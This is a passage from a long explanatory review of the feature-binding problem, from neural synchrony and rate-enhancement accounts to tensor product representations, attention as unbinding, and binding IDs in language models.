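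| 40 Hz | 25 ms | 2 objects | 5 objects | 25 objects |
| 60 Hz | 16.7 ms | 1 object | 3 objects | 16 objects |
| 90 Hz | 11.1 ms | 1 object | 2 objects | 11 objects |

People can usually hold about three or four objects in visual working memory. If each object takes up a 5-millisecond slot in a rhythm of 40 to 60 hertz, each cycle has room for three to five objects. The match is suggestive, but reasonable values for the rhythm's frequency and the precision of firing give anything from one object to 33. The match would be much stronger evidence if researchers measured both values independently and then used them to predict how many objects a person can hold.

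The division also gives an upper limit, and the number of objects that can be bound reliably is lower. Suppose five objects share a 25-millisecond cycle, and the timing of each spike has a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds. A detector can then pair spikes only if they are within 2.5 milliseconds of each other, since any larger gap brings them closer to the next slot. A colour spike would match its own object's shape spike about 62% of the time, and each neighbouring object's shape spike about 18% of the time. With two objects, the same amount of noise caused hardly any errors.

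The limit applies to objects, not to their features or the facts about them. A red square that is large, striped and moving takes up one slot, just as a plain square does. In Shastri and Ajjanagadde's network, Mary can be a recipient, an owner and a sister in the same phase. They estimated that such a system could handle at most about ten individuals, but many more facts about them.

John Lisman and Marco Idiart (1995) applied the same division to a slower rhythm in a model of short-term memory. Each item occupies a whole gamma cycle of about 25 milliseconds, whereas in binding by synchrony the objects have to share one gamma cycle. The full set of items repeats at 5 to 12 hertz, so each repetition lasts 83 to 200 milliseconds and has room for three to eight items.

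### Communication through coherence

In 2005 Pascal Fries proposed a related use for synchrony, called communication through coherence. Neurons in a rhythmically active group are easier to excite at some points in the cycle than at others. Gansel describes these oscillations as defining time windows in which excitation is effective. Spikes that arrive outside these windows have little effect on the receiving group. Two groups therefore communicate well only if their rhythms keep a suitable relation to each other, which is what "coherence" means here.

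Suppose one group of neurons in area V4 responds to the red square, another responds to the blue circle, and both send signals to the same neurons in a higher area. Attention to the square brings the rhythm of the higher neurons into line with that of the first group. Signals about the square now arrive when the higher neurons are excitable, while most signals about the circle arrive at other times and have little influence.

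Communication through coherence can produce a correct pairing, because the higher area receives "red" and "square" without "blue" and "circle". It does this by selecting one object, much as attention to a location does in feature integration theory. Binding by synchrony, unlike communication through coherence, requires the brain to keep both objects active in separate phases and to read from those phases which features belong together.

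The two proposals also differ on timing. Binding by synchrony, in its usual form, predicts that neurons coding the same object fire at almost the same moment. For communication, spikes need to reach the receiving neurons at the right moment, so a sender may have to fire several milliseconds earlier to allow for travel time. The brain could use rhythms to route signals even if synchrony does not record which features belong together. The rivalry experiment fits this possibility well, since the more synchronised neurons were those responding to the pattern the cats perceived.

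## From 1999: the case against synchrony, and the rival accounts

By the late 1990s several laboratories had found synchronised firing in the visual cortex, but no one had shown that the brain uses it to bind features. Shadlen and Movshon argued in 1999 that it probably does not, and they also doubted the recordings behind the hypothesis. Most of the direct tests that followed supported them.

### Marking a binding and working it out

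Shadlen and Movshon's first objection is that synchrony could mark which features belong together but could not determine which ones do. The same was true in Hummel and Biederman's network. Shadlen and Movshon illustrate the difficulty with a pile of overlapping arrows. Edges of two different arrows may line up and have the same colour, while the visible parts of a single arrow may be far apart because other arrows cover what lies between them. If neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) synchronised whenever nearby edges lined up, they would join edges from different arrows.

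Correct grouping requires information about which arrow is in front, and perhaps about what arrows look like. Higher areas could work out the groups and impose synchrony on V1 through feedback connections, but Shadlen and Movshon doubt that these connections are precise enough. They also see little reason to send V1 an answer that higher areas already have. Evidence from brain damage supports their view. Patients can lose the ability to bind after damage to both parietal lobes, as RM did, while damage to early visual areas causes other deficits.

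The second objection concerns how neurons would read the code. Synchrony stands out in Shadlen and Movshon's example of a neuron with ten inputs, but a real cortical neuron has 3,000 to 10,000 synapses. Shadlen and Movshon estimate that it receives several hundred excitatory spikes for each one it fires. If the number is 300 and the neuron fires ten times a second, it receives 3,000 spikes a second, or 15 in every 5 milliseconds, so almost every spike arrives together with others. A 1-millisecond window would contain only three, but cortical neurons probably cannot detect coincidences that precisely. Most of the reported synchrony was also much less precise, at 10 to 20 milliseconds.

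Visual stimuli can make neurons fire together, so if the brain used synchrony as its code for binding, a flickering display might disrupt grouping. Kiper and colleagues (1996) tested this with lines that people could separate into regions by orientation. Changing the relative timing of the lines made no difference. In other experiments, people used timing to separate a figure from its background when they had no other cue. The visual system can therefore group by timing, as it can by colour, but grouping by orientation does not seem to depend on timing.

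Shadlen and Movshon also found weaknesses in the original recordings. The 1989 paper on long and short bars reported its main comparison for only two cases. In the rivalry experiment, the researchers measured the cats' perception and neural activity separately, so the link between the two was indirect. Nikos Logothetis and colleagues recorded from monkeys while the animals reported what they saw, and found that neurons in several visual areas changed their firing rates when perception changed.

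### Direct tests in monkeys

Shadlen and Movshon considered a 1998 experiment by Victor Lamme and Henk Spekreijse the most direct test so far. Monkeys judged displays of short lines, some of which formed a figure against a background, while Lamme and Spekreijse recorded from separate groups of neurons in the visual cortex. They kept the lines at the two recorded positions the same and varied the rest of the display, so that the positions were either in the same region or on opposite sides of the figure's border. The hypothesis predicts more synchrony within a region, but they found no difference. However, the peaks in their correlograms were so broad that Lamme and Spekreijse may not have been measuring precisely timed spikes.

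Alexander Thiele and Gene Stoner (2003) returned to the overlapping striped patterns that people see as either one surface or two. They recorded from area MT in awake monkeys that only had to keep their eyes still. The neurons' preferred directions changed with the apparent number of surfaces. Synchrony was weaker when the pattern looked like a single surface, which is the opposite of what the synchrony account predicts.

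Most earlier studies had chosen neurons whose receptive fields, the parts of the visual field to which they respond, overlapped or lined up. Palanca and DeAngelis (2005), in *Does neuronal synchrony underlie visual feature grouping*, sampled a wider range of neuron pairs in area MT. They also used partly hidden objects, so they could change whether two visible parts belonged together without changing the image near either receptive field. Spike synchrony depended little on whether the parts belonged together.

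In 2004 Roelfsema, Lamme and Spekreijse gave monkeys a task that they could perform only by grouping. The monkeys looked at a point with a curve attached to it and a second curve nearby. They had to trace the attached curve mentally to its far end and then look at the red circle there. Meanwhile, the researchers recorded from V1 neurons that responded to different places on the two curves.

Roelfsema reports that the correlations were around 0.01, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and were no stronger within a curve than between the two curves. One of the three monkeys showed no synchrony. In the other two, the coincidences were spread over about 100 milliseconds, far too long for a gamma rhythm. The researchers could even design displays in which grouping reduced synchrony.

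These experiments, like the recordings that first supported the hypothesis, tested the grouping of edges, regions and motions, not the pairing of colours with shapes. They also covered only a few visual areas. But they found no reliable link between synchrony and grouping even in V1 and MT, where much of the favourable evidence had come from.

### Distance, delay and the reading of spikes

Roelfsema, a co-author of the rivalry experiment, later rejected the hypothesis on physiological grounds as well. Gamma synchrony between neurons weakens with distance and disappears within a few millimetres. In human V1, the neurons that respond to a giraffe's head can be centimetres from those that respond to its legs, so gamma synchrony could not link them.

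Slower rhythms extend further, and some researchers have proposed that alpha waves, at 8 to 12 hertz, bind features instead. Roelfsema replies that some people have no measurable alpha rhythm, and that alpha waves weaken when people attend to something. No one seems to have tested whether people without the rhythm make more binding errors. According to the programme for the Vision Sciences Society's *Reimagining the binding problem(s) for the 21st century* (2026), Ana Chica and colleagues found stronger alpha and beta waves when people combined colours and shapes correctly than when they mispaired them. They attribute the difference to processes such as preparation and the suppression of distractions, which could improve binding without recording which features belong together.

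Delays between areas cause a further problem. Spikes in area V2 follow those in V1 by about 3 milliseconds. If each later step added the same delay, neurons four steps away would fire 12 milliseconds late, almost half a cycle at 40 hertz. In the earlier two-object example, these neurons would fire at the same time as those for the wrong object. The brain could compensate for a fixed delay, but signals often reach an area by several routes with different numbers of steps.

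Mark Histed and John Maunsell tested whether synchronous spikes have more influence than scattered ones. They used light to activate V1 neurons in mice, with either a strong 3-millisecond pulse or a weak 100-millisecond one. Both produced about the same number of spikes, and the mice detected them equally well. This counts against the claim that other neurons respond more strongly to synchronous input. But the mice only had to notice the activity, so the experiment did not test whether the brain can use timing to tell two groups of spikes apart.

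Markus Siegel and colleagues came closer to finding separate phases for separate objects. While monkeys held two items in memory, prefrontal neurons carried the most information about each item at slightly different points in the gamma cycle, about 5 milliseconds apart. But the difference had little effect on decoding, since the researchers could decode both items at every point in the cycle with more than 90% of the maximum accuracy.

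The rhythm also depends heavily on what an animal is looking at. *Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination* (Besosa, Qin and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that gamma activity varies with the contrast and size of a stimulus, and that gamma synchrony is often weak or absent when awake animals view natural scenes. A general code for binding should work for faint objects and ordinary scenes too.

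### Singer's defence

In *Recurrent dynamics in the cerebral cortex*, Singer (2021) replied that critics had confused synchrony with oscillation. In awake animals, neurons synchronise in short bursts at irregular intervals. Any accompanying rhythm usually lasts only a few cycles, and sometimes there is none. Evidence that sustained rhythms are rare or unstable therefore does not rule out binding by brief synchronous episodes.

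This answers the objection about unstable rhythms, but not the results from curve tracing. A correlogram counts coincident spikes whether or not they recur rhythmically, so brief episodes of synchrony should still have produced a stronger peak for neurons on the same curve, unless they were very rare. Giving up regular rhythms also means giving up the simple scheme in which each object keeps its own place in a repeating cycle.

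On distance, Singer argues that V1 only needs to group simple elements such as edges. Synchrony could bind the attributes of whole objects in higher areas, where neurons already respond to complex combinations of features. On delay, he cites recordings in which neurons in opposite hemispheres fired together with no average lag, even though signals take time to cross. Cutting the connections between the hemispheres abolished this synchrony. Two-way connections can therefore cancel out a delay, at least between areas at the same level. The lag between V1 and V2 suggests that they do not always do so between levels.

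Singer also raises three objections to the main alternative, in which neurons bind features by raising their firing rates together. If the neurons for two objects all fire faster, their rates do not show which neurons belong to which object. A high rate is ambiguous, because it may only mean that the stimulus is bright or close to the one that makes the neuron fire most. Counting spikes is also too slow, as Gansel argues too.

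### Binding by raised firing rates

The idea that neurons form a group by firing faster together goes back to Donald Hebb in the 1940s. Roelfsema's version, binding by rate enhancement, has two stages. In the first, which begins when an image appears, signals sweep from lower to higher visual areas in about 100 milliseconds. Neurons respond according to their fixed preferences, and some are conjunction cells, which detect combinations that Roelfsema calls base groupings. A cell that responds to zebras, for example, indicates that a head, legs and stripes belong together.

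Experience can add to these hard-wired combinations. At the Vision Sciences Society symposium, Peter Tse and colleagues reported that practice made searches for some conjunctions almost as fast as searches for single features. Treisman and Gelade had found no such change in the two people they trained. But base groupings cannot cover every combination, and a cell that responds to zebras does not show which edges in a particular picture belong to the zebra.

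The second stage, incremental grouping, handles these cases. Neurons that code one part of an attended object raise their firing rates, and the increase spreads to neurons that code its other parts and features. It spreads through feedback from higher areas and horizontal connections within an area. The table uses invented rates, in spikes per second, to show how this would work for the two scenes with a square and a circle.

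| Neuron | First sweep, either scene | Attending to the square: red square, blue circle | Attending to the square: red circle, blue square |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| blue | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| square | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| circle | 20 | 20 | 20 |

During the first sweep, neurons fire at the same rates for both scenes. Once the viewer attends to the square, the neuron for its colour also fires faster. Location can link the shape to its colour, because attention raises activity at the square's position and recurrent connections pass the increase on to neurons that code the features there.

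Singer's second objection is that a very bright blue circle might also drive the "blue" neuron to 30 spikes per second. Roelfsema answers that grouping affects some neurons in each area and leaves others almost unchanged. Grouping is therefore the cause when only the first kind of "blue" neuron fires faster, and brightness is the cause when both kinds do. Researchers have used the activity of one population of V1 neurons to determine both a curve's contrast and whether a monkey was attending to it.

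Rate enhancement also partly explains how the brain works out which features to group. In V1, the increase spreads between edges that line up, touch or share a colour, all cues that people use to see objects. But Roelfsema acknowledges that researchers do not yet know which patterns of connections guide it to the right neurons in other areas. Shadlen and Movshon's first objection therefore still partly applies when a colour and a shape are represented in different areas.

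### How the increase spreads

Curve tracing gives the clearest picture of incremental grouping. V1 neurons at first respond equally to the target curve and the distractor, but later those on the target curve fire faster. The difference appears after about 113 milliseconds near the start of the curve and about 240 milliseconds near its end, so the increase seems to travel along the curve. People take longer to trace longer curves and trace faster when the curves are far apart. Roelfsema suggests that higher areas, whose neurons have large receptive fields, can cover widely spaced curves in a few big steps, while closely spaced curves require the finer resolution of V1.

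Danique Jeurissen and colleagues found a similar pattern when people decided whether two marks were on the same drawn object. The researchers modelled the spread as a chain of circles inside the object's outline, with large circles in wide parts and small ones in narrow parts. The smallest number of circles needed to connect the marks predicted response times with a correlation of 0.76. The model's predictions were less accurate when people could recognise the object, perhaps because feedback from shape-selective neurons then linked distant parts directly.

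These results show that raised firing accompanies grouping, but not that grouping depends on it. Kirchberger and colleagues tested this by using light to silence V1 in mice. When they silenced it from the start, the mice were almost blind. When they waited until just after the first sweep of activity, the mice could still detect a striped patch on a plain grey background but could no longer distinguish a textured figure from a textured background. Separating figures of this kind therefore requires later activity in V1. But the method silenced all of that later activity, so it did not show whether the increase in firing rate is itself necessary.

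*Visual Feature Binding Requires Reentry* describes related evidence from people doing a task that required them to combine two features. Participants saw six crosses, each made of a white bar and a coloured bar, and reported the orientation of the coloured bar in the cross marked by four dots. They were less accurate when the dots stayed on for 300 milliseconds after the crosses had gone. Researchers think that lingering dots disrupt feedback to early visual areas, which would explain the result if binding needs that feedback. But the experiment did not measure feedback or firing rates.

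### One label, one object

Because a raised rate is the only label, it can mark only one group at a time. If the neurons for the square and the circle all fired at 30 spikes per second, the pairing would be lost again, which is Singer's first objection. The brain could in principle use a different rate for each object, but Roelfsema finds it hard to imagine how other areas would select, say, the neurons with the second-highest rate. He accepts the limit of one group at a time and treats it as a prediction.

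Some evidence supports the prediction. Roos Houtkamp and Roelfsema asked people to trace several curves and found that people grouped only one curve at a time. People are also slow to respond to two stimuli in quick succession. They can begin to process both at once, but the later stages for the second must wait for the first. Roelfsema takes this as a sign that only one incremental group can guide action at a time, although other kinds of bottleneck could cause the same delay.

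People can nevertheless remember three or four objects, and Henderson and McClelland concluded that people can bind a few well-spaced objects in parallel. In Roelfsema's account, base groupings can represent several objects at once, but for combinations without a conjunction cell, the brain would have to group one object, store the result and move on to the next. Rate enhancement does not explain how memory then keeps the stored objects apart.

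The account closely resembles feature integration theory, but attention spreads through an object instead of selecting a location. This allows people to attend to one of two overlapping objects. The evidence for this account is better than that for synchrony, particularly for edges and figures. Applying it to arbitrary pairs of colours and shapes remains a plausible extension of those results.

### Is there a problem to solve?

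Other researchers argue that the binding problem rests on a mistaken picture of the brain. In 2012 Vincent Di Lollo called it ill-posed, arguing that visual neurons code several features together, so there are no separate features to join. Wolfe, who developed guided search, defended the problem against this argument in *The binding problem lives on* (2012). The behavioural evidence gives some reason to side with Wolfe, since people make binding errors regardless of how their neurons code features.

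*Beyond binding* (Scholte and de Haan, 2025) revived the challenge with newer evidence. In the visual cortex of ferrets, different combinations of orientation, length, direction and speed can activate the same groups of neurons. Human brain scans show colour and motion information in many areas. Scholte and de Haan also cite their own study of stroke patients, which found no reliable match between particular visual deficits and damage to supposedly specialised areas. They propose that the visual cortex represents combinations of features that commonly occur together in nature, and point out that artificial neural networks recognise objects without a separate binding step.

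Coding several features in one neuron does not by itself solve the binding problem. Suppose each of four neurons responds to one colour and one shape and simply adds the two responses.

| Neuron | Red square | Blue circle | Sum, first scene | Red circle | Blue square | Sum, second scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red + square | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| red + circle | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
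| blue + square | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| blue + circle | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Every neuron codes both colour and shape, yet the scenes produce identical activity. The activity can differ between them only if some neurons' response to a combination differs from the sum of their responses to its parts.

JohnMark Taylor and Yaoda Xu used brain scans to look for such responses and presented their findings at the same Vision Sciences Society symposium. They could decode both colour and form from almost every region of the ventral pathway, which handles object recognition. But these regions generally coded the two features independently and carried little information about particular combinations. The findings support Scholte and de Haan's claim that the features are not in separate places, but not the conclusion that the brain doesn't need to bind them. Brain scans average over many neurons,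 though, so they could miss a small number of conjunction cells.

Anne Sereno and Zhixian Han trained artificial networks to recognise objects and their locations. Networks with a separate pathway for each task were more accurate than networks with a single pathway, and the advantage grew with the number of objects. Separate processing may therefore be useful even though it creates a need for binding.

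Roelfsema and Serre (2026) objected to the 2025 paper in *Feature binding in biological and artificial vision*. Their opponents summarise the objection as the claim that the brain generally has to bind features across separate maps to perceive a coherent object. Roelfsema had earlier noted that artificial networks make binding errors too, as when the image generator DALL·E 2 was asked for a blue zebra and a red giraffe but drew a red zebra and a blue giraffe.

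In their rejoinder, Scholte and de Haan (2026) accept that brain areas specialise but deny that they handle features in isolation. In area V4, for instance, some patches respond more to colour and others more to form, but both carry information about position and contour. Scholte and de Haan argue that the first sweep is enough to recognise a face or a hand, whose shape, texture and colour usually occur together. They now agree that attention, grouping and recurrent processing are necessary when such regularities are not enough, or when a task requires identifying a relation, such as whose hand is visible.

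That concession covers the red square and the blue circle, since nothing in nature makes squares red. The remaining disagreement is about how much of everyday vision requires explicit binding, which may well be less than experiments with coloured letters suggest.

Arnold (2026), in *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, argues that the critics still have to explain systematic errors. In one illusion, red and green dots drift in opposite directions in the centre of a display, and the directions are reversed at the edges. People who look at the centre can wrongly see the red dots at the edges moving the same way as the red dots in the centre. In another illusion, a pattern regularly reverses direction and changes colour halfway between reversals. People tend to match each colour with an earlier period of motion. Arnold adds that the stroke study did link some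 selective losses of motion perception to damage in two regions.

The illusions show that viewers can combine colour and motion incorrectly even when both are plainly visible. They do not show that separate brain areas code the two features, because a population of neurons that codes both could make the same error.

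## From 1990: binding as multiplication, and when adding a tag is enough

Synchrony and raised firing rates are proposed signals that a brain might use to bind features. In the late 1980s, cognitive scientists began arguing over what mathematical operation lets a single pattern of activity record which features belong together. Multiplying feature vectors works, but adding them doesn't, as the two scenes with the same sum showed. A system that keeps its vectors separate can bind features more simply, by adding a tag to each vector.

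### A challenge to neural networks

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that the neural networks of the time could not represent structured thoughts. Suppose a network represents the belief that John loves Mary with three active features: "John as agent", "loves" and "Mary as patient" (the patient is whoever the action affects). The belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally then activates six features. The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary activates the same six, because "Mary as patient" does not specify whether Mary is loved or hated.

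The network could instead have a feature for each full combination, such as "agent of a loving of Mary". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that such a network would need about as many features as there are sentences. They cited an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

Separate features for each combination would also not explain what Fodor and Pylyshyn call systematicity. For example, anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They explain this by supposing that the two thoughts have the same parts in different arrangements. They accept that a neural network could implement a conventional symbol-processing machine, but in their view the symbols would then explain the thinking, and the network would only be the hardware.

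### Multiplying a filler by its role

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, set out to answer this challenge. Smolensky describes a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In "John loves the girl", for example, "the girl" fills the role of patient. Every role and every filler has its own vector. The tensor product binds a filler f to a role r by multiplying each number in f by each number in r, which gives a grid of numbers:

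(f ⊗ r)ᵢⱼ = fᵢ × rⱼ

The tensor product representation of a whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

S = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₖ ⊗ rₖ

For the coloured shapes, we can treat each shape as a role and its colour as the filler. Let red = (1, 0), blue = (0, 1), square = (0.6, 0.8) and circle = (0.8, −0.6). Each binding is then a two-by-two grid.

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| red ⊗ square | 0.6, 0.8 | 0, 0 |
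| blue ⊗ circle | 0, 0 | 0.8, −0.6 |
| **Sum, first scene** | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.8, −0.6 |
| red ⊗ circle | 0.8, −0.6 | 0, 0 |
| blue ⊗ square | 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| **Sum, second scene** | 0.8, −0.6 | 0.6, 0.8 |

The two sums now differ. To find the square's colour, the system takes the dot product of each row with the vector for "square", an operation called unbinding. For the first scene:

Top row: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1

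Bottom row: 0.8 × 0.6 + (−0.6) × 0.8 = 0

The result is (1, 0), which is red. The same steps give (0, 1), or blue, for the second scene.

If the vectors for square and circle were (1, 0) and (0, 1), each of the four places in the grid would be a conjunction cell, responding to just one combination, such as a red square. Smolensky shows that nearly all earlier ways of representing structure in neural networks are special cases of the tensor product.

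Other choices of vectors can take much less space. Smolensky proved that unbinding can recover every filler exactly if the vectors for the roles the current structure uses are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose a system has ten colours and a thousand shapes, each with a vector of ten numbers. The grid needs only 100 places, whereas a separate conjunction cell for each pairing would require 10,000 cells. If a scene contains two shapes, their colours can be recovered exactly as long as neither shape's vector is a multiple of the other's.

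The drawback is that the correct unbinding vector depends on which other roles are present. Suppose that square = (1, 0) and circle = (0.6, 0.8), which have a dot product of 0.6. Unbinding the first scene with the vector for "square" gives (1, 0.6), which is red plus 0.6 of blue. Unbinding with (1, −0.75) gives pure red, because that vector has a dot product of 1 with "square" and 0 with "circle". But the system has to calculate this vector, and would need a different one if the other shape were a triangle. If the role vectors are orthogonal (at right angles, with a dot product of zero) and have length 1, each can serve as its own unbinding vector.

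### Roles that tell objects apart

Multiplication does not help if every object has the same roles. With "colour" and "shape" as the roles, both scenes give:

red ⊗ colour + blue ⊗ colour + square ⊗ shape + circle ⊗ shape

This has the same flaw as "Mary as patient". Smolensky illustrates it with pairs of letters. If the roles are "first letter" and "second letter", the pairs ab and cd together have the same representation as ad and cb. One solution is to give the letter a the role "followed by b", just as the earlier example used a colour's shape as its role.

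Another is to give each object an arbitrary tag, t₁ or t₂, and multiply all the object's features by it. The first scene becomes:

(red + square) ⊗ t₁ + (blue + circle) ⊗ t₂

Unbinding also works in the other direction, from filler to role. If the feature vectors are mutually orthogonal and the tags are too, unbinding with "square" returns t₁, and unbinding with t₁ then returns red + square. The tags serve the same function as the phases in Shastri and Ajjanagadde's network.

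Tensor products answer part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. The vector for "red" is the same in a red square and a red circle, so a system that can represent one has the parts for the other. But the challenge was to explain systematicity without merely implementing a symbol system, and *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether Smolensky's model or its rivals had done so. Smolensky had shown that a network can hold this kind of structure, but he had not explained why a network would have to.

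### Plate's compressed codes

Tensor products also grow quickly. Binding two vectors of 512 numbers gives 262,144 numbers, and binding the result to a third gives about 134 million. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, kept the size fixed by adding up the grid's entries along its diagonals. This operation is called circular convolution. For two vectors c and x of n numbers each, entry j of the result is:

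tⱼ = c₀xⱼ + c₁xⱼ₋₁ + … + cₙ₋₁xⱼ₋ₙ₊₁

The subscripts wrap around, so when n = 3 the first entry is c₀x₀ + c₁x₂ + c₂x₁. The result also has n numbers, so the system can bind it again or store it as part of a larger structure.

The compression makes retrieval noisy. A related operation, circular correlation, approximately reverses the binding and returns the original vector plus noise. If the numbers in the vectors are random and independent, with mean zero and variance 1/n, the variance of the noise is inversely proportional to n. Each extra pair stored in the same vector adds noise. Retrieval therefore needs a clean-up memory, which holds the vector for every item in the system and returns the one closest to the noisy result.

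Plate estimates that a vector of 512 numbers can comfortably hold three pairs chosen from 1,024 items. That is only about 60 bits of information, because the vector stores just enough to recognise the items and the clean-up memory supplies the rest.

### When adding a tag is enough

Suppose that a system adds tags to features instead of multiplying. In the first scene, red and square receive t₁, while blue and circle receive t₂. In the second scene, the colours exchange tags. If the system sums everything into one pooled vector, it gets:

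First scene: (red + t₁) + (square + t₁) + (blue + t₂) + (circle + t₂)

Second scene: (blue + t₁) + (square + t₁) + (red + t₂) + (circle + t₂)

Both equal red + blue + square + circle + 2t₁ + 2t₂. The sum shows which features and tags were present, but not which tag went with which feature.

If the system multiplies by the tags instead, the difference between the two scenes is:

(red − blue) ⊗ t₁ + (blue − red) ⊗ t₂ = (red − blue) ⊗ (t₁ − t₂)

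This is zero only if the two colours have the same vector or the two tags do. A product therefore survives pooling.

Now suppose that the system adds the tags but keeps a separate vector for each feature, as a transformer does for each token.

| Token | First scene | Second scene |
|---|---|---|
| red | red + t₁ | red + t₂ |
| blue | blue + t₂ | blue + t₁ |
| square | square + t₁ | square + t₁ |
| circle | circle + t₂ | circle + t₂ |

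A later step can now recover the binding without any multiplication in the stored vectors. It can take the tag from "square" and look for the colour with the same tag, as long as it can read the tag separately from the content, for example because the two occupy different directions in the vector.

A system can also convert an added tag into a form that survives pooling, if it does so before the vectors merge. If "red" and t₁ each have their own coordinate in the vector, with a value of 0 or 1, a hidden unit in a transformer's feedforward step can compute max(0, red + t₁ − 1), which equals their product for these values. The class token that Huang and colleagues tested kept some information about pairings, so it must have contained more than a sum of separately tagged features.

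A transformer can also lose a binding partway through its layers. In *Enhancing the Transformer With Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving*, Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with (a/b)/(c/d) and (a/d)/(c/b), using a simplified transformer with one attention head per layer and no feedforward steps. In the first expression, token a adds information from b to its vector, and token c adds information from d. If another token then attends equally to a and c, it receives the contents of a and c plus the transformed contents of b and d. The second expression gives the same total.

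To fix this, they multiply whatever each head retrieves by a role vector computed from the receiving token. On a large set of mathematics problems, their model answered 81.9% correctly, compared with 79.5% for an ordinary transformer. A version slightly smaller than the ordinary transformer scored 80.5%, but on problems beyond the training range it scored 52.0%, against the ordinary transformer's 53.3%. These differences are small. Ordinary transformers also have several heads and feedforward steps, and the paper acknowledges that either might resolve the ambiguity.

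### How attention compares tags

The attention step can find a matching tag and retrieve its content in one operation. Suppose the key matrix extracts only the tag from each colour's vector, the value matrix extracts only the colour, and the query matrix extracts the tag from "square". The dot product of the query with each key measures how well the tags match.

Let t₁ = (1, 0) and t₂ = (0.6, 0.8), so that the tags overlap. In the first scene, "square" and "red" carry t₁ and "blue" carries t₂. Leaving out all other tokens, the scores are:

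Square's query with red's key: 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

Square's query with blue's key: 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6

Without the softmax, attention multiplies each colour by its score and returns red plus 0.6 of blue, the same mixture that the overlapping roles produced earlier. The softmax changes this mixture by an amount that depends on the size of the scores. Training can make the queries and keys larger, which multiplies both scores by the same factor.

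| Method | Scores | Weight on red | Weight on blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No softmax | 1 and 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Softmax | 1 and 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Softmax, scores × 5 | 5 and 3 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Softmax, scores × 10 | 10 and 6 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

If the scores are large enough, the output is almost purely red despite the overlap. In the second scene, "blue" carries t₁, so the weights swap and the output is almost purely blue.

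Attention does the multiplication missing from the stored vectors when it multiplies each colour by a weight that depends on its tag. Adding a tag is enough for a transformer because the model can delay the multiplication until it computes the answer.

### What is proved about attention, and what is interpretation

The link between attention and tensor products is exact if the model leaves out the softmax. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, write the output for a query q, with keys k and values v, in two ways:

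v₁(k₁ · q) + v₂(k₂ · q) + … = (v₁ ⊗ k₁ + v₂ ⊗ k₂ + …) q

The left side is attention without the softmax. The right side uses the query to unbind a tensor product representation, with keys as roles and values as fillers. The two are equal for any keys, values and query, so Smolensky's results on interference apply. If each key has d numbers, at most d keys can be orthogonal, and a model that stores more than d pairs will retrieve mixtures of values. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) raises this limit to d² by binding each value to two keys.

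Linear transformers use a version of this formula. They apply a function to the keys and queries first, usually normalise the result, and keep a running sum of the products instead of every token's key and value.

Standard transformers do use the softmax, so the identity does not carry over to them in this form. Each weight depends on how the query compares with all the keys, so the model has no fixed sum of products to unbind and must keep the key-value pairs separate. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) treats the softmax as a separation step that favours the best match. Without noise, the ideal step would return only the value whose key matches best. The softmax therefore makes attention less like a literal tensor product but better at looking up a binding.

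Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, extends the comparison to the whole transformer. Dhayalkar interprets attention weights as performing "soft unbinding", which retrieves a blend of fillers weighted by how well each role matches the query. The token vector that accumulates results from layer to layer is interpreted as a sum of bindings. Dhayalkar gives no theorem or experiment to establish this interpretation, but expects it to fit best when keys are nearly orthogonal and attention falls on few tokens, and acknowledges that real models often depart from both conditions. Dhayalkar also leaves open what would make the two systems equivalent.

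Even the exact identity doesn't show whether a model's keys contain an object's tag, a word's position or the word itself, because it holds whatever the keys contain. That depends on the model's training, so researchers have to find out by experiment. However, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) already approximates the internal vectors of several trained models with transformed sums of tensor products.

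## From 2023: language models tag entities and attributes

A transformer could bind features by adding a matching tag to separate token vectors. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) looked for such tags, which they call binding IDs, in two families of language models, LLaMA and Pythia, and found them in every sufficiently large model they studied. A binding ID marks an entity and an attribute as members of the same pair but contains no information about either one.

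### Two people and two countries

In most of their experiments, the model reads a short text saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then has to name the city where Bob lives. It learned in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the text links Bob to Thailand, so the token vectors must hold that link. The people are the entities, and the countries are their attributes.

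A model could store the link in two ways. "France" comes after "Alice", so an attention step could copy "Alice" into the vector for "France". Alternatively, the model could give "Alice" and "France" one tag and "Bob" and "Thailand" another, and answer a question about Bob by finding the country with Bob's tag.

To find out which it does, Feng and Steinhardt used activation patching on LLaMA-30B. They replaced a token's vectors at every layer with vectors from a second text, such as one about Carol in Italy and Dan in Japan, and kept the other tokens' vectors fixed.

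If the model uses tags, researchers should be able to replace one member of a pair without replacing the other. "Italy" is in the first pair of its text, so it would have the same tag as "France". When the vectors for "Italy" replace those for "France", the model should place Alice in Rome and still place Bob in Bangkok. If the vectors for "Italy" contained "Carol" instead of a tag, no country in the text would match Alice. The model's answers fitted the tag account. When the researchers replaced the vectors for both "Alice" and "France" with those for "Carol" and "Italy", the model placed Carol in Rome. Asked about Alice, it gave all the possible answers roughly equal probabilities.

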